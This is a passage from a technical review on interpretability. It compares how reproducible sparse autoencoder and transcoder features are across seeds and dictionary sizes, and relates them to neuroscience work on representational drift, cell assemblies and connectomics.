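Engels and colleagues proposed that a two-dimensional feature is reducible to two simpler ones if, for some choice of axes, its coordinates vary independently or are never active together. Two independent factors that fill a square meet this criterion, so an investigator should treat them as two directions. A unit circle does not meet it under any rotation of the axes. Its coordinates are uncorrelated but still dependent, since when one is 1, the other must be 0.

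The right unit can also depend on the operation. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) cites evidence that language models compare numbers along straight directions, although the numbers lie on curves. It proposes that the projection onto a line supports judgements of order, while the rest of the curve distinguishes one number from another. If so, the direction would be the right unit for judging which number is larger. Moving three days forward, however, rotates the circle of days by an angle φ. The new horizontal coordinate, cos θ · cos φ − sin θ · sin φ, depends on both of the old coordinates, so a researcher who followed only one of the two directions could not predict the answer.

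## Repeated runs and null controls: whether the same units come back

Researchers can repeat their work in three ways to check a proposed unit. They can analyse the same activity again, with a new random starting point or a different number of units. They can measure the same brain a month later. Or they can study another brain or network that learned separately, as Dravid and colleagues did when they matched neurons across separately trained models. A failure to find the same units means something different in each case. If two SAEs produce different units from the same activations, the network cannot be the cause, because it has not changed. If a mouse's neurons respond differently after a month, its brain may have changed.

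### A new seed for the same activity

An SAE starts training with random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with different seeds on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and they used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both.

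Paulo and Belrose paired every feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other. They chose the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1. They did this once for the encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active, and once for the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, 42% of features were shared. For SAEs trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, 30% were.

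A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the threshold is fairly lenient. Two features that each match a third could even be at right angles to each other. But chance produces hardly any matches, because in 768 dimensions the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.15 with it.

When nine SAEs were trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If each feature had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Features must therefore differ widely in how often they return, from almost every time to almost never.

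Features that don't return can still be easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A feature like this may be missing from the second SAE because that SAE had no room for it. If a network had 100,000 equally useful features and each SAE could hold 16,000 of them, two SAEs might share only 16% of their features even though every feature was real. Low overlap is therefore stronger evidence that an SAE's dictionary is incomplete than that its features are false.

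Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement fell with larger dictionaries and more active features, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for *TopK* SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero. They warn that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, which may explain why an earlier study could match features across layers so well.

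### How often each feature returns

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual features return. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each and 64 active at a time. Only the initial weights differed. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated

```
p_i = (number of other SAEs with a decoder direction at cosine ≥ 0.7) / 95
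```

The average was about 0.75. The researchers call a feature stable if it returned in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it returned in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable, about 10% were unstable, and the remaining 38% fell in between. The paper also reports 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size, so the exact shares are uncertain. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42% partly because this test leaves out the encoder, though the model, layer and dictionary size also differ.

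The unstable features were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they tended to concern spelling. A typical unstable feature responded to words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar constructions. A language model's descriptions of the features included the word "substring" for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups using only the descriptions, with 88% accuracy on 100 examples.

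To find out how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, which more than made up for unstable features being active less often. Even so, removing unstable features barely affected the reconstruction and only modestly worsened the model's predictions, while removing stable features did much more damage. These results are averages over all text, so a feature that is essential for one unusual kind of sentence could still look unimportant, just as a unit that matters to one class of image barely affects a classifier's overall accuracy.

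### Stable subspaces with unstable axes

Individual unstable features rarely return, but they tend to occupy the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main axes of the unstable directions in one SAE could approximate the unstable directions in another almost as well as the second SAE's own axes. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked about as well on others.

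A small example shows how a space can be reproducible when its axes are not. Suppose one SAE has three features along perpendicular axes, and another has these instead:

```
(−1, 2, 2)/3      (2, −1, 2)/3      (2, 2, −1)/3
```

The new directions also have length 1, are perpendicular to one another, and span the same three-dimensional space. But none has a cosine above 0.67 with any of the original axes, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. If the network's activity tends to lie along the original axes, training for sparsity favors those axes. If the activity forms a round cloud, as Gaussian sources do, the seed determines which axes the SAE learns.

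In the second case, a researcher can say that the network uses this three-dimensional space, but not that it has a feature along a particular axis. Ablating the whole space should give the same result in any laboratory, while the result of ablating one axis would depend on which SAE the laboratory used.

In GPT-2, however, the unstable features effectively fill 59% to 65% of the model's 768 dimensions by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, compared with about 80% for stable ones. Some of the overlap between SAEs is unsurprising, because the unstable features still fill 450 to 500 dimensions, and even a random 500-dimensional subspace captures 65% of a typical vector's squared length.

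Unstable axes also don't prove that the network has no preferred axes. Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activity in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, and many did not match the true ones. The researchers could recover those 20 better by taking examples with one active unstable feature, subtracting everything the stable features explained, and grouping what was left. This method isn't practical for a language model because it requires knowing how many features to look for, but it shows that instability can come from the SAE rather than from a lack of real features. Instability can also come from a curved manifold, which SAEs can tile in many ways.

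### A different dictionary size

Even if every seed gave the same features, those features might depend on how many the researcher chose to learn. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete, and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

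Their test of completeness, *stitching*, adds a feature from a large SAE to a smaller one and measures how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the new feature should replace existing ones.

Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features on GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these 657 features responds to the phrase "make sure". When that feature is active, the smallest SAE's average squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smallest SAE is therefore incomplete, and Leask and colleagues found similar gaps at each increase in size they examined,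 up to 12,288 features.

To test whether features are atomic, they trained a *meta-SAE*, which takes the decoder directions of another SAE as its data. It approximated each of 49,152 directions by combining about four from a dictionary of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein. Related features might also have overlapping directions, in which case the Einstein direction would partly point towards "scientist" even if it were a separate unit.

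Leask and colleagues explain how a large dictionary can lead to composite features. Suppose every object in the data is red, green or blue, and is a circle, square or triangle. Six features, one for each colour and shape, can represent every object with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination, can do so with one active at a time. The L1 penalty favours the nine, as it favoured the combined feature for a cup in the recall task. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular, the penalty for a blue square is 2 with the six features and about 1.41 with the nine. An SAE with room for nine features will therefore tend to learn "blue square", and an SAE limited to six will tend to learn "blue" and "square". Runs with different seeds could all learn the same nine combinations, even though the six simpler features describe how the objects vary.

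This example depends on restricted data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves that a sparse dictionary is the only efficient one if its directions are suitably distinct, every combination of up to K features occurs, and their strengths vary freely. The example fails the last two conditions, because no object is both red and blue and every colour has the same strength. If some squares were pale blue and others vivid blue, a single "blue square" direction could not represent them all exactly.

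*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* also predicts that, as its dictionary grows, an SAE recovers more of the network's features, starting with the most common. Tests on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, gave this some support. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to about 131,000. Narrower features replaced some broad ones at intermediate sizes, but the broad ones returned in the largest dictionaries. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal components. These results make the choice of size look less arbitrary than Leask and colleagues suggest. But a feature can persist at every size without being atomic, and SAEs may behave differently on a language model's middle layers.

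Whether the same features come back also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million. Even the smallest amount gave a reconstruction close to the reference. But by Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion, the share of features in one type of SAE that matched the reference was 2% with 5 million vectors and 29% with 50 million. SAEs therefore need much less data to reconstruct activations well than to learn reproducible features. The SAEs may also have started from the same random weights, since the matched features in two of the three printed examples have identical index numbers. If so, agreement between different seeds could be even lower.

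### The same brain, weeks later

Neuroscientists can record from the same brain repeatedly, though they cannot rerun its learning from the start. In *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) followed neurons in mice for about a month. The mice had already learned to run through a virtual maze and turn left or right according to a visual cue, and their performance stayed steady. The relationship between each neuron's activity and the task was mostly stable within a day but changed greatly over weeks, and different neurons came to carry the information about the cue and the animal's position. The population's statistical properties were similar each day. Neuroscientists call the gradual change in what individual neurons represent *representational drift*.

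Population patterns can be more stable than the neurons that researchers record. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, recorded for up to two years from monkeys' motor, premotor and somatosensory cortex during a reaching task. They reduced each day's activity to a few dimensions, then found the linear transformation that best matched one day's paths through that space to another's. After this alignment, a decoder trained on one day could predict movements on another. Decoders that used the recorded neurons directly became much less accurate.

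The alignment step chooses axes to maximise agreement, so a high correlation between days is partly a result of the method. The decoder's success is better evidence, because the alignment did not use the movements the decoder had to predict. Electrodes shift and pick up different cells over two years, so much of the turnover may have come from recording different neurons rather than from drift, in which the same neurons change what they do.

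A population pattern can stay stable while the neurons carrying it change, much as a subspace can stay stable while the SAE features change between seeds, but the causes are different. Drift changes the brain itself, so downstream neurons must either adjust or be insensitive to the changes for behaviour to stay the same. Training a second SAE with a new seed leaves the language model unchanged, so nothing in the model has to compensate. Drift is therefore a poor justification for disagreement between SAEs, although it is a good reason not to dismiss a cell assembly because some of its members have changed. The closest counterpart to drift in a language model would be further training of the model itself.

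Ghosh and colleagues report that earlier work found the spaces spanned by SAE features to be similar even across different language models. This similarity suggests that the data or the task favours certain representations, but it does not identify the axes each model uses within the shared space.

### Randomly initialised networks as a control

A unit that comes back in repeated runs might still be a by-product of the method, so researchers also need to know what the method finds in a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They asked a language model to describe 100 features from each SAE and to use the descriptions to identify the tokens that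 activate each feature.

In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. They performed close to chance for a control that gave a token new random numbers each time the token appeared.

The comparison with this control suggests an explanation. Text is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences, and random weights can preserve that structure. Suppose the input `x` is a mixture `D z` of sparse features `z`. Multiplying it by a random matrix `W` gives

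```
W x = (W D) z
```

which is a mixture of the same sparse features along new directions. An SAE can recover them, and a feature that responds to the word "dog" is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about dogs.

Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in random models features tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer. They conclude that a high average interpretability score is weak evidence of learned computation, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

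Agreement across seeds seems to be a better test. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a "dead-salmon" control, named after a famous brain-imaging demonstration in which uncorrected statistics showed apparent activity in a dead fish. They repeated their procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, and the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had good descriptions. The stability of SAE features in the trained GPT-2 therefore does not follow from the architecture or the text alone.

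### Artificial data and frozen features

Artificial data allow a more direct test, because researchers know the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and activated about 20 at a time. Some features were common and others very rare. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7% to 9%. All four found mainly the most common features.

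When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. *BatchTopK*, which limits the average number of active features across a batch rather than the number for each input, recovered only three of the 3,200. Both methods reconstructed much of the activity, so reconstruction is very weak evidence that the features are correct.

The test is unusually hard, though. In the compressed-sensing formula that Klindt and colleagues use, K · log(N/K) is about 102 for these data, slightly more than the 100 available dimensions. For the Gemma autoencoder discussed earlier, it was 162, with 2,304 dimensions available. The poor recovery rates may therefore understate how well real SAEs recover features. But TopK's near-perfect result shows that at least the equally common features were recoverable.

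Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with versions in which random weights stayed partly or wholly fixed. In one version, the decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. On standard tests, the baselines with fixed or constrained weights scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

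These results are damaging for the tests, but a cosine of 0.8 still leaves room for learning. A unit-length direction with that cosine to its random starting point can also have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction. That is large, since two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With completely fixed directions, the SAE explained only 58% of the variance.

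Comparing seeds would probably detect the constrained SAEs. If a direction from each of two such SAEs started out unrelated to the other and both moved as far as they could towards the same feature, the cosine between them would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. That is too low to match at the 0.7 threshold, even though both SAEs might pass the standard tests. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAE features also stay close to their random starting points. That can't be true of Gerasimov and colleagues' stable features, which reached similar directions from dozens of unrelated starts.

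Other work makes the artificial data more realistic. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) include features that are correlated or arranged in hierarchies. They report that one type of SAE, which selects features in steps, improves its reconstruction by exploiting interference between features without learning the true ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds a perfect SAE, built from the true features, to a set of deliberately damaged ones, to test whether a benchmark scores the perfect SAE well and the damaged ones poorly.

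### Does more agreement mean more truth?

Because stability can reveal failures that other tests miss, Barez and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside reconstruction error. Several methods can also increase it. The choice of SAE alone makes a large difference, as Gerasimov and colleagues found at layer 7 of GPT-2:

| Type of SAE | Average active features | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
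|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active features, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. The most stable SAE has the worst reconstruction, but a more stable SAE doesn't always reconstruct worse. JumpReLU with about 93 active features and TopK with 80 both explained 90.2% of the variance, but 3.8% of JumpReLU's features were unstable, compared with 11.8% of TopK's.

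When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of TopK features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. Giving more weight to errors in directions where the activity varies little also reduced instability, but substantially worsened ordinary reconstruction. Other researchers have tied features to examples in the data, put features in a fixed order, or trained SAEs on text the model generated.

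Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, instead penalised the squared size of the SAE's weights. In Pythia-70M, the share of surviving features that met the strict matching criterion across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, but the penalty eliminated about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 at one setting. Thirty-five per cent of 1,699 is about 600, compared with at most about 330 before, so the number of matching features rose far less than their share. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary.

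They also tried *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity as it writes, to see whether the text moves towards the feature's supposed meaning. The penalty raised the success rate from 6.3% to 13.0%, but this covers only features with a usable description. Of the 300 features they sampled from the penalised SAE, 115 had none, and counting those as failures would lower its rate to 8%.

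Pooling features from several SAEs preserves more of the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features this way, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. Its scores rose slightly on two standard tests and fell on two others. During that training, some features moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

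A pooled dictionary is more stable because the researchers selected its features for stability, so its stability is no longer independent evidence that the features are real. Agreement can also come from something the runs share, such as a bias in the method. Using the same seed twice guarantees perfect agreement. Principal component analysis gives the same components every time on the same recording, yet those components can blend separate cell assemblies. An L1 penalty that favours a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features will do so with every seed.

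The comparison between TopK and BatchTopK is a reason to be cautious about ranking methods by stability. The two were almost equally stable on GPT-2, but TopK recovered far more of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. These results come from different data, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, researchers who want to claim that a stabilising method finds truer features should show that it recovers more of them in data where the true features are known.

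If a feature returns across seeds, that is useful evidence that its direction depends on the network and the method rather than on chance in one run. If it doesn't return, a researcher should be reluctant to base a claim on that direction, though the network may still use the space around it. Two features with matching directions also may not do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore compares the effects of ablating matched features, and recommends reporting how many pairs have similar effects on the output alongside how many have similar directions. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs with similar effects on the output rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

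## Connections: circuits built from neurons or from learned features

*The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* points out that Hebb's definition of a cell assembly included the pathways that connect its neurons. Most methods for detecting assemblies use only the neurons' activity, because researchers could rarely record neurons and trace their synapses in the same animal. Researchers in *functional connectomics* now do both in the same piece of tissue.

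### Wiring between neurons with similar responses

The largest dataset of this kind, MICrONS, comes from the visual cortex of one mouse. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes how researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then imaged the tissue with an electron microscope and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

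In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used these data to test whether excitatory neurons connect preferentially to neurons with similar responses. They traced the axons, or output fibres, of 148 neurons to 4,811 recorded targets. They trained an artificial network to imitate each neuron, and measured how similar two neurons were by correlating their predicted responses to 250 new video clips.

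Neighbouring neurons often respond alike, so an axon that connected at random to neurons it passed would still seem selective. Ding and colleagues therefore compared each neuron's targets with cells whose dendrites, or input branches, came within 5 micrometres of its axon but received no synapse from it. Such cells are common, since neurons within the primary visual cortex formed only about 1.1 synapses for each millimetre that an axon and a dendrite ran close together.

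The connected cells responded most similarly, followed by the near misses and then other cells in the same region. This held within the primary visual cortex, within higher visual areas, and in both directions between them. Axons tended to run near cells that preferred similar features and similar places in the visual field. But whether an axon formed a synapse with a nearby cell generally depended only on the preferred features.

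Similarity is a very weak predictor of the size of a synapse, which is a rough guide to its strength. Ding and colleagues report a correlation of 0.032 across 6,608 connected pairs. Their p-value would imply a correlation nearer 0.12, but even that would account for less than 2% of the variation in size.

They also found that, in three of the four kinds of projection, cells receiving input from the same neuron resembled one another more than the pairwise preference predicts. Training an artificial recurrent network of 1,000 units on image classification produced both this pattern and the pairwise preference. Removing connections between similar units from the trained network harmed accuracy more than removing randomly chosen connections of equal strength, so this kind of wiring can be useful.

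All the biological evidence comes from one mouse. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* confirms the preference with a different measure of similarity and 706 connected pairs, but it uses the same dataset. The reconstructions also miss some synapses, so some connected pairs are counted as controls, which probably makes the effect look smaller than it is.

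Neurons that connect mostly to similar neurons do not necessarily form assemblies. For example, head-direction cells whose preferred directions are spread evenly around a circle could follow this wiring rule without dividing into separate groups.

In the preprint *Hebb's Vision*, Wagner-Carena, Kate and colleagues tested Hebb's prediction more directly by identifying assemblies in recordings from mouse visual cortex and examining the wiring of the same cells. The assemblies responded more reliably to repeated films than random groups of the same size did. Direct excitatory connections between members were not markedly stronger than other connections, but assemblies had stronger indirect inhibitory connections to cells in other assemblies. If the result holds up, assemblies may be real groups that stay distinct mainly by suppressing one another, which differs from the mechanism Hebb proposed.

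Shared input may matter too. In *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, Ecker, Egas Santander and colleagues (2024) found assemblies in a simulated cortex of 186,665 neurons. Knowing a neuron's input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex, removed up to 30% of the uncertainty about whether it belonged to an assembly. Knowing the connections among cortical neurons removed up to 22%, and knowing the position of synapses on the dendrites removed up to 10%. Although the researchers knew every connection in the simulation, no single aspect of the wiring came close to determining which neurons belonged to an assembly.

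### Why known weights are not yet a circuit

In a language model, too, researchers know every weight. But Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, which gives about 100 billion pairs of neurons from different layers. The neurons in each pair are directly connected through the residual stream, and the strength of that connection is the dot product of the earlier neuron's output weights and the later neuron's input weights. Almost none of these products will be exactly zero, and even a large one may be irrelevant, because the two neurons may never be active on the same text.

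Replacing neurons with learned features does not remove this problem. In the earlier example of three features that share a plane, a readout of one feature picks up −½ from each of the others when they are active. In a table of weights, this interference looks just like an inhibitory connection that serves a purpose. Researchers therefore usually choose a set of nodes and ask which connections matter for a particular prompt or task.

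### Attribution graphs and their error terms

An *attribution graph* shows how active units contribute to one another and to the output on a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built such graphs from the features of *transcoders*. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output from a few active features:

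```
f_i(x) = ReLU( e_i · x + b_i )
MLP(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) d_i + c + error(x)
```

The vector `e_i` determines which inputs activate feature i, `d_i` is the direction that the feature writes to the residual stream, and `b_i` and `c` are learned constants. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which one feature can write to several later layers.

To draw the graph, they hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their values for the prompt. An active feature i then adds a simple amount to the input of a later feature j:

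```
contribution of i to j = f_i(x) · (d_i · e_j)
```

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3, and its direction has a dot product of 0.4 with the encoder of a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the "say Austin" feature's input. If that input totals 2 and other known sources supply 0.5, the remaining 0.3 comes from error terms.

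An error term is the gap between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. Including it as a node in the graph makes the totals correct, but doesn't explain what that part of the activity represents or how the model computed it. A graph can look tidy even when an important step passes through an error node.

Holding attention fixed leaves a second gap, because the graph then does not explain why the model attends where it does. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, add that the general weights between transcoder features are noisy, so a clean graph requires a separate attribution for each prompt.

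### Subject–verb agreement in Llama

Circuits made of the model's own neurons need no such error terms. Researchers had mostly avoided neuron circuits because they seemed far larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues tested this belief on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

The experiment used four kinds of sentence. In the simplest, the model sees "The parents" and has to prefer "are" to "is". In the others, a second noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or the sentence contains a relative clause. Each kind had 300 pairs of sentences for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it, with a singular subject in one sentence of each pair and a plural subject in the other.

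The score, `m`, is the model's logit for the correct verb minus its logit for the incorrect one, where a logit is the raw score that the model turns into a probability. To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues ablated other nodes by setting them to their average activity, then calculated

```
faithfulness = ( m(circuit kept)    − m(all ablated) ) / ( m(full model) − m(all ablated) )
completeness = ( m(circuit ablated) − m(all ablated) ) / ( m(full model) − m(all ablated) )
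```

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model scores 4, and ablating every node lowers this to 0.5. If the circuit alone scores 3.65, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model scores 0.85 without the circuit, its completeness is 0.1. Both measures are needed because a model may contain two duplicate mechanisms. Either one could be perfectly faithful. But removing it would leave the other working, so its completeness would be close to 1.

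### The wrong measuring point

Earlier comparisons treated the MLP's output coordinates as neurons. In this model, each layer's MLP has 14,336 hidden neurons, and a matrix combines their activations into 4,096 output coordinates, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues measured the hidden neurons instead and found circuits about 100 times smaller.

If one hidden neuron produces the whole effect and the matrix spreads it evenly over the output, the circuit needs one node before the matrix but about 3,700 coordinates after it to keep 90% of the effect. Arora and colleagues propose that the difference arises because the hidden layer has a privileged basis, which the output lacks. An SAE trained on the output can learn its own directions, so the arbitrary axes do not handicap it. The earlier comparison therefore set learned directions against axes that nobody had reason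 to expect to be meaningful.

A smaller gap remained, and it came from the method for choosing nodes. Arora and colleagues first used Integrated Gradients, which estimates a node's importance by moving its activity in steps from its value in one sentence to its value in the paired sentence, and averaging the gradient of the score along the way. In deep models the estimate can be noisy. Their preferred method, RelP, needs only one gradient:

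```
importance of v = ( v(x) − v(x′) ) · ∂m/∂v
```

Here `v(x)` is the node's activity in the original sentence and `v(x′)` is its activity in the paired one. RelP calculates the gradient in a simplified copy of the model that treats the attention patterns, the scaling in the normalisation layers and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as constants. Each neuron still contains one multiplication, which would make the gradient method count contributions twice. For example, if a neuron multiplies 3 by 2, the method credits 6 to each factor, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient at this multiplication, so the credits add up to 6. It uses the simplified copy only to select the nodes and takes the final scores from the original model.

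With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the SAE features. Even if no neuron is counted at more than one position in the sentence, that is about 0.04% of the model's MLP neurons. Hidden neurons also outperformed MLP outputs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in tests that selected nodes without paired sentences.

A person could read through 200 neurons, but the connections are far more numerous. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many for a person to read through.

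Some important neurons have no single clear meaning. In a larger circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron responds positively to plural nouns in several languages, but another responds positively to the English word "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns.

### Beyond grammar templates

Agreement is an unusually easy task for a small circuit. The score compares only two forms of one verb, and the test sentences follow the same templates as the sentences used to find the circuit. Ablation sets neurons to their average activity, which can preserve whatever the sentences have in common. The result therefore shows that a few neurons control the choice between singular and plural, but the rest of the model may still be needed to get to that choice. This fits the evidence from Shilov and colleagues, whose small groups explained MLP contributions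 on only about a tenth of ordinary prompts.

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions about state capitals. For the question about Dallas, they found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, for ideas such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those that Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoder features in another model. Scaling a group's activity up or down changed the model's first choice for five of the six groups. Changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions.

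This extends the finding beyond grammar, but the researchers picked the 23 neurons by hand, partly because they were easy to interpret. The result is good evidence that neurons can reveal an intermediate step in a computation, but much weaker evidence that a short list of neurons would explain the whole answer or that the approach would work equally well for open-ended text.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

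Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) offer a reason why the two kinds of circuit looked alike. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, they found that many features in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models were nearly copies of single MLP neurons.

Each neuron in these models computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a nonlinearity, and multiplies the two results. Its activation can be positive or negative, and different inputs can produce each sign, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two signs as separate units. They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7.

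Neuron features were rare in early layers but often accounted for around half of all feature activations in late ones. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary and 58% to 83% of activations. Their share of activations was larger because they fire far more often than other features.

They also account for much of the agreement between seeds. The table shows results from pairs of transcoders trained on one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

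| Features per transcoder | Shared between two seeds | Shared features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that neuron features may be the only consistent structure in the MLP that transcoders learn. But about 11,500 reproducible features in the bottom row match no single neuron, which is a reason for caution. Neuron features accounted for only 13% to 25% of activations in these transcoders, so their share depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained.

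A test of the computation itself gives stronger support. The *Jacobian* is the matrix that describes how a small change in each input to the MLP would change each output. A transcoder can predict the outputs well but have the wrong Jacobian, which would mislead anyone using it to trace causes. On Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone scored the same, while the remaining features alone scored only about 0.05. This counts against the remaining features as a description of how the MLP works, though even the neuron features leave much of the Jacobian unexplained.

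The match between features and neurons is also easy to induce. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder with neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of features that were at least moderately aligned with a neuron after training (a cosine above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. Very different dictionaries can therefore satisfy the training objective.

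Some features do combine neurons usefully. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 become active, and none of them is specific to red. Transcoder features mix two to four neurons and produce a cleaner "red" unit. Transcoders are also better at representing particular two-word phrases. In a test of 1,500 phrases, the text that most activated the best transcoder feature for each phrase contained that phrase 76% of the time. The text that most activated the best neuron almost never did.

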